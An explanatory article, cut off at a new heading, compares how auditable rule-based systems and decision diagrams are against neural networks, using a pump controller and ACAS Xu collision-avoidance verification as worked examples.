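# Whether rule-based systems and decision diagrams can be audited better than neural networks

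## What rules and decision diagrams are, and what an auditor asks of them

Symbolic artificial intelligence methods use explicit statements, such as facts, if-then rules and yes/no tests, that people can read and change one at a time. Neural networks, which underlie most current AI, instead learn large arrays of numbers (weights) from examples. A rule-based system applies if-then rules to facts to reach conclusions. A decision diagram is a graph of tests in which a path from the top to an end point gives the answer. Engineers and public bodies use such programs to control railway signals, raise hospital alerts and work out benefit payments, and an assessor, a court or a regulator may later ask for an explanation of a particular output.

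Advocates of symbolic methods hold that the methods themselves provide this account. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that symbolic knowledge structures make an AI system's decisions traceable and auditable because people can follow its inputs, outputs and intermediate steps, and that the resulting audit trails help to enforce regulatory compliance. They are writing about systems that combine neural networks with symbolic knowledge, and their argument about auditing depends on the symbolic part. Literal Labs, which sells software for training rule-like classifiers on sensor data, makes the claim more bluntly. Its web page *Explainable AI* describes every decision as "traceable to a logical rule, with no explanation gap", under the heading "Auditability is complete". The company contrasts this with tools that explain a neural network after the fact. Those tools build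 a simplified model of the network's behaviour, which can be right on average but wrong about the decision being audited.

Much of this is correct, but whether it is enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. A very small controller can illustrate this.

### A pump and seven rules

One example is a pump controller with four yes/no inputs. *Manual* means that the operator has pressed the stop button, and *high* means that the pressure reading is above a set threshold. The inputs *s1* and *s2* mean that the first and second pressure sensors have passed their self-tests. The controller has three outputs: *shut* stops the pump, *run* leaves it running, and *warn* leaves it running and alerts the operator. If *manual* is true, the output is *shut*. Otherwise, if *high* is false, the output is *run*. In all other cases, the output is *shut* if both *s1* and *s2* are true, and *warn* if either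 is false.

A propositional rule contains only statements that are true or false as they stand, with no variables in them. A Horn clause (after the logician Alfred Horn) is a rule with any number of conditions, all required, and at most one conclusion. Its conditions have to be plain statements, so "not high" needs a name of its own. Let the input stage therefore supply one statement from each of four pairs: manual or auto, high or normal, s1-good or s1-bad, s2-good or s2-bad. The policy then becomes seven Horn clauses:

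- R1: if manual, then shut.
- R2: if auto and normal, then run.
- R3: if auto and high, then alarm.
- R4: if s1-good and s2-good, then confirmed.
- R5: if alarm and confirmed, then shut.
- R6: if alarm and s1-bad, then warn.
- R7: if alarm and s2-bad, then warn.

A clause with at most one conclusion can also have none, in which case it forbids a combination of conditions, such as "run" together with "shut". *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (2026) uses such clauses to state that one variable's value leaves another variable inactive.

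Forward chaining applies the rules in rounds until a round adds no new statement. *Minimum-Cost Robust Evidence Certificates for Horn Reasoning under Correlated Source Failures* (Yang, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which $X_0$ is the set of input facts and $X_{i+1}$ is $X_i$ together with the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all lie in $X_i$. The result is the union of these sets. The process must stop because each round before the last adds at least one statement from a finite vocabulary.

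Suppose the operator has not pressed the button, the pressure is high, sensor 1 is good and sensor 2 is bad. The starting facts are auto, high, s1-good and s2-bad. In the first round, R3 fires and adds alarm, but R4 does not fire because s2-good is missing. In the second round, R7 fires and adds warn. The third round adds nothing. The inference trace, the record of which rules fired or which path the program followed for one input, has two lines: R3 from auto and high, then R7 from alarm and s2-bad. Anyone who has the seven rules can reproduce the trace by hand. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, part of an online textbook at artint.info, explains that the procedure can derive every logical consequence of the rules and facts, so if shut is missing at the end, it does not follow from the rules and these facts.

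This is also fast, because the program doesn't have to recheck every rule in every round. In a method that Yang credits to Dowling and Gallier (1984), each rule has a counter of conditions still unmet. When a statement becomes established, the program lowers the counter by one for only the rules that list it as a condition, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. The program visits each condition at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the total length of the rules. The pump's rules contain thirteen conditions, so no input could require lowering a counter more than thirteen times. The run above does so eight times.

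The direction in which a program applies rules can change how many steps it takes. Lecture slides from UNSW, the University of New South Wales, give an example with two columns of $n$ statements, where either statement in one row implies both statements in the next row up, and no facts are given. A simple backward search from a goal in the top row tries every route down and fails after about $2^n$ steps. Forward chaining stops at once because it has no fact to start from.

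Rules with alternatives in the conclusion ("valve A or valve B is open") are not in Horn form, and nobody knows a method for them that is fast in every case. Engineers give such problems to SAT or SMT solvers. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every logical constraint in a set. An SMT solver does the same for constraints that also involve numbers, such as a pressure above 8 bar.

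Reasoning with rules also gets harder when they refer to objects in general, as in "for every pump *x*, if manual(*x*), then shut(*x*)." Logicians call such rules first-order. If the list of pumps is finite, a program can still write out every instance and proceed as before, though a rule that mentions three pumps at once has eight million instances in a plant with 200 of them. Yang counts this expansion separately from the linear-time result. A program can no longer write out every instance when the rules contain function symbols, which build new objects out of old ones. For example, *next(t)* builds the moment after *t*, so the rules range over *t*, *next(t)*, *next(next(t))* and so on without end. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) states that Horn programs with function symbols have the expressive power of Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer, and are therefore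 undecidable. A systematic search will eventually find the trace of any conclusion that follows, but it may never end if the conclusion does not follow, and no general procedure can tell in advance which is the case. Datalog, a restricted Horn language without function symbols, remains decidable but can express less.

*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) describes symbolic AI as "fully predictable systems", which is fair for the pump but too strong for symbolic AI as a whole. Every step of a first-order rule set can be legible even when nobody can tell whether the rule set will finish running.

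### The same pump as a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph of yes/no tests with shared branches that computes a true/false function. The pump has three outputs, so it needs an algebraic decision diagram (ADD), a BDD whose end points may hold any value, such as a class, a score or an action. Some authors call this a multi-terminal BDD. *ADD-Lib* (Gossen, Murtovi and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a software framework for these diagrams, lists what ADDs inherit from BDDs once the order of the inputs is fixed: each function has exactly one diagram, that diagram is as small as possible, and no path tests the same input twice.

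With the order manual, high, s1, s2, the pump's diagram first tests manual. If manual is yes, the result is shut; if no, the diagram tests high. If high is no, the result is run; if yes, the diagram tests s1. A bad s1 leads to warn, and a good one leads to the test of s2, where good gives shut and bad gives warn. Branches with the same result share an end point, so the diagram has four tests and three end points. The full table of the same function has sixteen rows, of which nine give shut, four give run and three give warn. For the input traced earlier, the path is manual no, high yes, s1 good, s2 bad, warn. It includes a test of s1, although the answer for this input does not depend on s1.

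A program can obtain this diagram by shrinking a full tree. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, gives three steps to repeat until none applies:

- Merge end points that hold the same value.
- Merge two tests of the same input if their yes-branches lead to one place and their no-branches lead to one place.
- Delete a test if both its branches lead to the same place.

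The pump's full tree has fifteen tests and sixteen end points. Merging identical end points leaves three (shut, warn and run). Every branch below "manual: yes" leads to shut, so the seven tests there are redundant. The three tests below "manual: no, high: no" are also redundant, because they all lead to run. Below "manual: no, high: yes", a bad s1 gives warn whatever s2 is, which removes one more test and leaves four.

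In 1986, Bryant proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* that, for a fixed order of inputs, every true/false function has exactly one reduced diagram, called its canonical form. The proof is by induction on the number of inputs that affect the function. Splitting the function on the first of these inputs gives two halves that depend on fewer inputs, so each already has a unique reduced diagram, and the only reduced way to join them is with a single test of that input on top.

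Canonical form lets an auditor compare two programs by comparing their graphs. Suppose an engineer tidies the pump's policy so that it checks pressure first. If the pressure is not high, the policy returns run; otherwise, if manual is yes, it returns shut; the remaining rules are unchanged. The new policy reads much like the original, but under the same input order its diagram has five tests instead of four, so the two policies must differ on some inputs. Bryant also gave an algorithm that combines two diagrams in time roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. A program can use it to build a third diagram that marks where the two policies differ, then follow a path in it to find such an input. For the pump, that path is manual yes, high no, where the new policy keeps the pump running after the operator presses stop.

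An inference trace would have exposed this fault only if the auditor had happened to pick one of the four affected rows out of sixteen. Comparing the diagrams checks all sixteen. This is verification, which means showing that a system meets its written specification, and it provides stronger evidence than any number of single traces.

### How large a diagram can become

As far as anyone knows, deciding whether two logical expressions always agree is intractable in the worst case. If comparing finished diagrams is quick, then building them must be the hard part.

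The order of the inputs can greatly change the size of a decision diagram. The pump's diagram grows from four tests to six if the order is s1, s2, high, manual. For a larger example, suppose there are $n$ pumps, each with an alarm and a valve, and the diagram must determine whether any pump has its alarm on and its valve open. By Bryant's count, the diagram has $2n+2$ vertices (tests and end points together) if each alarm is followed by its own valve, but $2^{n+1}$ if all the alarms come before all the valves. With twenty pumps, that is 42 vertices against 2,097,152. A program that reads the inputs in pairs has to store only whether it has found a match and the state of the current alarm. If it reads all the alarms first, it must store which ones were on, so the diagram needs a separate branch for every combination. Finding the best order is intractable in general, though in Bryant's experience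 a person who understands the problem can usually choose a good one.

For some functions, no input order keeps the diagram small. Bryant proved that for any order of the inputs, at least one output bit of a circuit that multiplies two $n$-bit numbers needs at least $2^{n/8}$ vertices, and he suspected the true figure was far higher. Experiments supported his suspicion. Up to 8 bits, the outputs needed no more than 5,000 vertices, but beyond 10 bits some needed more than 100,000. Slides that share the title of the 1992 survey, *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, give 40,563,945 nodes for all outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, with the count growing 2.86-fold for each further bit. At that rate, 32 bits would take about 800 trillion nodes. For addition, by contrast, Bryant's survey gives linear growth if the order interleaves the bits of the two numbers, though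 growth is exponential if all the bits of one number come first.

Rules over named yes/no conditions will therefore often compile into a diagram of manageable size, while rules that contain arithmetic may not. The pump avoids this problem because other code compares the pressure with the threshold and passes on only a yes or a no. Nobody can read a diagram of 100,000 nodes from end to end, but a single path through it contains at most one test per input, so an auditor's trace of one decision stays short.

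### What a neural network does instead

A small neural network could run the same pump. It would take the four inputs as zeros and ones and have a middle layer of eight units and three output units. Each middle unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Each output unit computes a weighted sum of those eight values and adds a constant, and the largest of the three results determines whether the output is shut, warn or run. The network has 67 weights and constants in total.

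A program can record every product and sum in this computation, and an auditor can repeat them exactly. But no step corresponds to "alarm" or "confirmed", so the record explains the output only by showing that the arithmetic is correct.

At this size, that hardly matters for verification. An auditor can run all sixteen inputs through the network and compare the answers with the policy, which is as conclusive as comparing diagrams. This stops working when the inputs are too many, or too finely graded, to try one by one. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls requirements on deep networks notoriously difficult to check, and adds that the available guarantees often rest on simplified assumptions or expensive computation. Diagrams have limits too, as the multiplier shows. Which limit a given system reaches first has to be determined case by case.

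### Three records that go by the name of traceability

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) says that the auditor of an automated business process needs to know why a step ran when it did, what evidence the system considered, and whether the formal constraints held. The pump's inference trace directly shows why a step ran. The paper calls a symbolic process trace "faithful by construction" because the trace consists of the steps that produced the result. A language model's written rationale, by contrast, is a reconstruction that may not match what the model computed. The advocates' claim is strongest for this kind of traceability.

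Safety engineers usually use "traceability" in a different sense, to mean requirements traceability, the set of documented links from each requirement to design, code and tests, and back. For the pump, one requirement might be that the operator's button stops the pump whatever the sensors report. Its links would lead to R1 and to tests of the eight rows in which manual is on. Each rule also has to link back to a requirement. If an assessor points at R6 and nobody can produce the requirement behind it, the rule may be an old guess or a leftover. Such links are easier to draw for separate rules than for 67 weights, because a requirement can correspond to a rule but hardly to a weight. People still have to draw the links and keep them up to date, and forward chaining doesn't help with that.

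An audit log is the stored record of inputs, outputs and software versions used to reconstruct a past decision. A useful entry for the pump would hold the time, the four inputs, the output, the version of the rule set and the threshold in force. Without the version, an investigator could rerun last March's inputs on today's rules and get a complete trace of a decision the pump never made. Symbolic systems have no advantage here, since a company can store a network's weights and inputs and replay them just as well. A good log also does not show that the system behaves well. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of systems that learn by trial and reward, separates checks on the log, such as whether it has been tampered with and whether a replay matches, from measurements of what the system does in new situations. According to the paper, a perfect score on the log checks "does not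 certify the policy", meaning the system's learned way of choosing actions.

### What the pump's trace cannot tell

Suppose the threshold for *high* is 8 bar, but the pipe downstream is safe only up to 6. At 7 bar the input stage supplies auto and normal, R2 fires, the pump runs, and the pipe bursts. This happens even though the trace is faithful, the log is intact, the links to the requirements are in order, and the diagram matches the written policy on all sixteen rows. The failure is in validation, which means showing that the specification is right for the real task. The seven rules don't include the 8 bar threshold, and even if they did, an auditor would need to know about the pipe to see that it was wrong.

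R6 and R7 raise a similar doubt. They keep the pump running at high pressure when a sensor has failed its self-test, on the theory that a doubtful reading should not stop production. A plant engineer might well want the pump to stop. The trace shows that the rule fired, which gives the engineer something definite to object to, but it contains no argument for the rule. More generally, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that, for systems combining networks with logic, proving that a model satisfies its formal specification guarantees what the user wanted only if the specification captures it faithfully.

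R4 treats two good sensors as confirmation of the reading. If both sensors draw on one power supply, a voltage fault could distort both readings while both self-tests still pass, and the second sensor would then confirm very little. The trace would still list s1-good and s2-good as two separate facts, as it would for independent sensors, because the rules don't include where the facts come from.

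An analyst can add that information with Yang's method, which lists the sources that each piece of evidence depends on and then tests whether a conclusion survives the loss of any $k$ sources. In one of Yang's examples, a product can be released if it passes any two of three checks. If each check has its own source, losing one source leaves two checks and the release stands. If two checks share a source, losing that source leaves only one check and the release fails. The test takes polynomial time for a fixed $k$, but it is coNP-complete when $k$ is part of the input, so no efficient general method is known. A dependency such as the shared cable can therefore move from validation to verification, provided that someone knows about it and records it. Even then, the method covers only the loss of sources, and would not detect a sensor that keeps reporting a wrong value.

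## Aircraft collision avoidance: tables, neural networks and decision diagrams compared

The pump controller has only sixteen possible inputs, so an auditor can check any version of it by trying them all. Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft is a harder test because it can involve up to hundreds of millions of input states. Engineers have built its decision logic as lookup tables, neural networks and binary decision diagrams.

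The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that advise a manoeuvre when two aircraft may collide. ACAS Xa is for large airliners and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. The comparison concerns the ACAS Xu logic that advises horizontal turns. This logic has five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

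The system uses seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the system's own aircraft, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The sixth, which the papers call $\tau$, is the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The seventh is the previous advisory, which helps keep the advice consistent from one second to the next.

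### Where the tables come from

Nobody wrote this logic as rules of the form "if the intruder is close and on the left, turn right". The developers described encounters as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, possible actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and costs. A collision is very costly, and a disruptive alert costs something too. A program then used dynamic programming to work out the expected total cost $Q(s,a)$ of giving advisory $a$ in state $s$. In its standard form, the calculation is

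$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The table stores these costs for a grid of states, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest cost. (Some of the papers reverse the sign and pick the highest score.)

The first table took hundreds of gigabytes, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, which was far too large for an aircraft. The developers made it 180 times smaller by thinning out the grid where the scores changed smoothly, but it still held 600 million numbers for 120 million states and took more than 2 GB. Older certified avionics would need something below about 120 MB.

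An auditor who traces one decision through such a table finds a single cell with five costs in it. The lookup is repeatable, but to explain those values the auditor has to look at the probabilities and costs the developers chose and, to some extent, which grid points they dropped. Engineers still judge the smaller versions against this table.

### Forty-five networks and ten properties

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues replaced the table with one neural network of about 600,000 numbers, a thousandth as many as in the table. The network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states. When the table's advisory was a turn, the network gave the same turn 90 to 94% of the time.

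The network still did better than the table in simulation. Across 1.5 million encounters, weighted by how likely each one is, the chance of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. This is probably because the table rounds every reading to the nearest grid point, while the network uses the reading itself and sometimes advises a turn a little earlier. The simulated encounters concentrated on near misses, so they are weaker evidence about unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. Even so, when the network departs from the table, it violates the specification but does not necessarily give worse advice in flight.

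To speed up the calculation, the developers then replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each pairing of the five possible previous advisories with nine values of $\tau$ from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units and produces five scores. That makes about 13,000 weights per network.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) present an SMT solver of the same name for proving properties of these networks. As in the pump's network, each unit has two modes and either passes its total on or outputs zero. Once the modes of all 300 units are fixed, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, can decide whether any input breaks a given property. Trying every combination of modes would mean checking up to $2^{300}$ cases. Reluplex instead allows a unit's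 values to violate the unit's rule temporarily and repairs them as it searches. It splits a unit into its two modes only after repeated repairs have failed. The researchers often needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

The researchers tested ten properties. Property 3 requires that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Property 4 covers a slower intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved each of these for all 42 networks to which it applied, and proved four more properties on one network each. Property 1 held on 41 networks, but the solver ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, which the researchers later judged acceptable. Property 8 also failed, with the solver finding an input for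 which the network's output differed from its table.

Reluplex took almost 110 hours of computing to check property 1, and 50 hours to check property 6 on a single network. It also used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could make its proofs unsound. Later tools handle larger problems, but a 2023 evaluation found none that was both complete and scalable.

### Collisions with perfect sensors

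All ten properties concern a single output from a network. But a collision develops over many seconds of advice and turning, so a network could satisfy every property and still steer an aircraft into another one. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks and the aircraft's motion together.

The program works backwards from unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. From each group of unsafe states, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keeps only the positions in which the network would have given the advisory in question, and repeats. If the chain reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, the system can fail to prevent that collision. To keep the number of cases finite,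 the program rounds the inputs before running the network. When it finds a collision, it replays it on the original network without rounding.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. Within a minute, the program still found collisions. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but couldn't get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Random simulation would have been a poor way to find the more extreme cases. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions on average, but 150 million produced none in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than about 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

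Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe under the same assumptions when the aircraft's own speed is restricted to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes.

It is less clear how much of this the networks caused, because Bak and Tran didn't run the same search on the original table. The slow aircraft might well have collided under the table too, since it was in trouble from the moment the intruder came into range. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory, both of which would change the design. Another collision looks more like a network fault, because the advice flipped where the intruder's direction jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Those two values represent the same direction but are very different inputs.

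### Turning a table into a decision diagram

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) instead kept the table's advice exactly. They started from five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table has 10 values of $\tau$, 41 distances, 39 values for each angle and 12 for each speed, which gives about 90 million states.

A BDD tests yes/no inputs, so each state must be encoded in bits. Thirty are enough, with four each for $\tau$ and the speeds and six each for the distance and the angles. Boniol and colleagues used Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in exactly one bit. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a small step in distance could change four bits at once. In Gray code, they are 0100 and 1100. Neighbouring states usually share an advisory, so giving them similar codes produces more identical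 branches that can be merged.

For each state, the program forms a condition that only that state's thirty bits satisfy. It then uses "or" to join the conditions of all states with the same advisory. This produces one BDD per advisory, which returns true for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory.

The order of the bits affects the diagram's size here, as it did for Bryant's alarms and valves. The logic that applies after a strong right turn needed 902,180 nodes with the original table's order and 483,638 with an order found by automatic search. The new order puts the coarsest bits of the distance, angles and speeds first and $\tau$ near the end, which keeps close together the inputs that jointly describe a position.

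The program then checks that the five BDDs assign exactly one advisory to each state. It combines each pair with "and", and every result is the diagram that is always false, so no state has two advisories. It combines all five with "or" to confirm that every state has one. One BDD is therefore redundant, because a state that belongs to none of the other four must belong to the fifth. The researchers dropped the largest and joined the rest into a single diagram, with two extra bits at the top that select which advisory to test. An ADD with the five advisories as its end points could also represent the same function.

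Leaving the fifth advisory implicit has a side effect that a certifier would want to examine. Thirty bits have about 1.07 billion combinations, but only 90 million of them represent a state. If a fault in the input stage produced one of the other combinations, all four stored BDDs would return false and the system would give the fifth advisory by default, which is weak left in the example after a strong right turn. The proof of equivalence covers only valid codes, so something else has to guarantee that the codes are valid.

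Checking a property now takes a few operations on diagrams. Let $A$ describe the states and the advisories that the system gives in them, $P$ the situations to which the property applies, and $R$ the required outcome. The program builds

$$A \wedge P \wedge \neg R$$

and looks at whether it is empty. If it is, the property holds in every state of the grid. If it isn't, any path to "true" is a counterexample. Conditions that compare inputs with each other are no problem either. Boniol and colleagues proved on all five tables that the advice is "clear of conflict" when a distant intruder approaches from behind and is no faster than the system's own aircraft.

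Reluplex, however, considers every real number in a range, while the diagram contains only grid points. If the 39 angles are evenly spaced, they lie about 9.5 degrees apart, and some of the properties allow an angle to vary by less than one degree. Checking such a property on the diagram may cover only one grid value. The check is exact for the logic after inputs are rounded, but an aircraft a few degrees away may round to a different cell.

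### Do the tables break their own rules?

Boniol and colleagues report that four of the ten Reluplex properties fail in the tables themselves. Properties 1 and 2 fail on three of the five tables, and properties 5 and 7 fail on two. They looked up each counterexample in the original table and found that it was a violation there too. They conclude that researchers had proved that the networks have properties the reference logic lacks.

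What Katz and colleagues had claimed explains most of this discrepancy. They stated properties 5 and 7 only for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and both hold on that table. They fail only when extended to other previous advisories. Property 7 was also the one on which Reluplex ran out of time, and property 2 had already failed on nearly all the networks. That leaves property 1, which requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. Property 2 also concerns scores. The BDDs contain no scores, so they must have been tested against some other version of both properties, which the paper does not state.

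Property 8 requires that, after a weak left advisory and with large vertical separation, the advice in a certain region is either "clear of conflict" or weak left again. The table satisfies this property, but the network does not.

The counterexamples are still useful because someone then has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong. Property 1 may be wrong, even though it sounds like common sense. It applies to an aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, which would reach a nearly stationary intruder straight ahead at the minimum distance of about 55,950 feet in 49 seconds or less. A turn may be quite reasonable in that case. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the higher-level properties should be the ground truth, which is a matter of validation that can't be settled with diagrams or solvers.

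### Size, speed and a doubtful accuracy figure

The next table gives Boniol and colleagues' results. The memory figures are for one previous advisory, which corresponds to one lookup table, nine networks or one BDD.

| | Lookup table | Networks | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 944 MB | 0.5 MB | 1.8–2.8 MB |
| Same advice as the table, no turn needed | 100% | 92–99% | 100% |
| Same advice as the table, turn needed | 100% | 57–70% | 100% |
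| Average time, desktop | 123 µs | 1.6 µs | 0.45 µs |
| Longest time, desktop | 8.0 ms | 3.0 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Average time, small embedded board | does not fit | 514 µs | 7.4 µs |

The memory comparison somewhat overstates the BDDs' advantage, because the lookup tables also store the costs of all the advisories. A table with only the chosen advisory for each state would need about 90 MB at one byte per state, or 34 MB at three bits. The largest BDD is still twelve times smaller than the 34 MB table.

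Speed hardly matters for the choice, because ACAS X updates its advice about once a second and the slowest network on any board took 16 milliseconds. The network timings also look unreliable, because the shortest, 9 nanoseconds, is too short for the 13,000 multiplications that one network needs. It matters more for certification that a version of the BDD on a programmable chip always finished within 2.2 microseconds.

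The networks that scored 57 to 70% were trained on a different table from the five used in the test, so the figure doesn't measure how well networks can learn those five. The networks are the early prototypes of Julian and colleagues, and their training table had 120 million states in all. The five test tables have about 450 million, with a different set of values for $\tau$.

The networks may also have been tested on states they were not designed for. Boniol and colleagues picked the first network for each previous advisory, which is the one for $\tau = 0$, when the aircraft are already at the same height. The paper describes a comparison over all the states in each test set and mentions no restriction to $\tau = 0$. If the test sets included other values of $\tau$, the networks were run on states that the real design would send to one of the other forty.

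So the low agreement combines approximation error with a change of tables and perhaps misuse of the networks, and nobody can tell from the published numbers how much each contributes. The earlier figure of 90 to 94% on turning advisories better indicates how well a network can reproduce its own table, though it was measured on the single large network. A fair comparison would train new networks on the five tables and test each one only in its own range of $\tau$. None of this affects the BDDs' exact agreement. A network of practical size will probably always get some states wrong, which leaves the question of how to handle them.

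### What the diagrams gain and lose

The five BDDs become about 1.5 million lines of C code. No assessor will read them, and reading them would not help much. A path through the diagram tests up to thirty bits of Gray code, such as the fourth bit of the distance index, and ends in an advisory. The path is a complete and faithful trace of the inference, but it explains the advisory no better than the table's cell did. An assessor also can't trace requirements line by line, because no requirement corresponds to a particular node. Boniol and colleagues instead ran the generated code on every entry of the tables and compared the answers. This exhaustive testing provides strong evidence, but an engineer could test a network on every grid point in the same way.

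The BDDs also leave out the cost of each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders because it combines the costs for all of them before it chooses. Suppose that weak left costs 10 and weak right costs 12 for one intruder, while weak left costs 60 and weak right costs 11 for another. Weak left is best for the first intruder alone, but weak right has the lower total cost (23 against 70). A diagram that returns only "weak left" for the first and "weak right" for the second gives no basis for choosing between them. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limit and estimate that storing the minimum cost would take about 15 more bits and substantially increase the diagram's size.

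The same loss affects encounters with one intruder when the sensors are uncertain. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu represents an uncertain position as several weighted possible states and picks the advisory with the best weighted score across them, which also requires the scores. The BDD is therefore exactly equivalent to the table for looking up the best advisory in one known state, but this is only part of what the table is used for in flight.

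### Safety Nets: a network with a list of its mistakes

Engineers who prefer networks answer the complaint about inexactness by finding the states in which the network is wrong, storing the right answers in a small table, and having the system check that table first. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed this combination, called a Safety Net, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*.

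Their version covers continuous regions as well as grid points. It divides the input space into boxes whose corners are grid points, and uses verification tools to check whether the table gives every advisory that the network can give inside each box. Boxes that fail go into the stored table. The study fixed both aircraft's speeds and set $\tau$ to zero, which left 304,000 boxes. Even so, the slower solvers needed 48 to 63 hours for each type of network.

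Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, took a simpler approach. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored a correction for each wrong answer. The corrected networks therefore match the reference table at every grid point, though a worse network needs a longer list of corrections. The researchers argue that the method's design guarantees that it meets several of the European aviation regulator's objectives for machine learning.

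The tests covered two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. For horizontal advice, the networks were right on 99.65% of the grid on average, and they and their corrections took up 4.76 MiB. For vertical advice, the networks were right on 97.77%, and the total was 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it corrections. More compact storage could reduce the vertical system to an estimated 20 MiB.

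The horizontal figure comes from a much smaller problem than the BDDs do, so it is less competitive with them than it looks. The test system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which leaves only about 430,000 states for each previous advisory, some 200 times fewer than in each table that Boniol and colleagues compressed. Christensen and colleagues warn that a production system would be considerably larger. They estimate that the full specification would need roughly 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in one of their horizontal networks.

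A rough calculation suggests that neural networks with stored corrections might still compete with BDDs on size. If networks could reach 99.65% accuracy on a table of 90 million states, about 314,000 corrections would remain. At five bytes each, these would take up 1.6 MB, about the size of a BDD. Nobody has demonstrated that accuracy at this scale. Boniol and colleagues put a Safety Net at 65 MB or more per table, but their figure comes from an earlier thesis in which one input was fixed, so it doesn't settle the question either.

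Christensen and colleagues got their best results with Safety Nets by training the networks to output the best advisory rather than the scores. Like the BDDs, these networks therefore can't combine the costs of several intruders.

Where the BDD and the Safety Net both reproduce the table exactly, a property proved on the BDD also holds for the Safety Net at the same grid points. An engineer could therefore use a BDD for verification on the ground and run a different representation on the aircraft. The diagrams' clearest advantage is in verification, because one operation can examine 90 million states together and return a counterexample.

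### Checking the advice against the motion of aircraft

An exact copy of a table also copies its mistakes. Finding them requires a model of how aircraft move, like the one Bak and Tran used for the networks. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and others, applied this idea to an ACAS X table in 2015. A hybrid system here mixes continuous motion with separate decisions, such as a change of advisory. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their solver with this work.

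For each vertical advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, the set of relative positions from which an aircraft that follows the advisory will stay clear of the intruder. They proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems and the predecessor of KeYmaera X. The proof covers continuous motion, not only the points of a grid, but it relies on assumptions about how the intruder flies and how the pilot responds.

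They then compared these regions with the advice of the ACAS X version under development at the time, and found cases in which the table's advisory lay outside the theorem's safe region. Such a conflict doesn't always lead to a collision, because the system can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later, but it gives the developers a specific encounter to examine. The conflicts are in the table itself, before any compression. On a finite grid, a safe region is a set of states, so the emptiness test that Boniol and colleagues used for their properties could also search a whole table for such conflicts.

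## A random forest turned into one decision diagram, and whether its path is a reason

Each step on a path through the collision-avoidance diagrams tests one bit of an encoded number, so the path accurately shows how the diagram reached its output but is unreadable to a person. Researchers at TU Dortmund University build diagrams whose steps are ordinary comparisons, such as whether a flower's petal is shorter than 2.45 cm. They start from random forests, a popular type of classifier for data in tables. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each learned from a different random sample of the same examples. Each tree votes for a class, and the forest chooses the class with the most votes. Anyone can follow a single tree from its root to a leaf, but to trace one decision by a forest of 100 trees, an auditor has to follow 100 paths and count the votes.

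### Merging the trees

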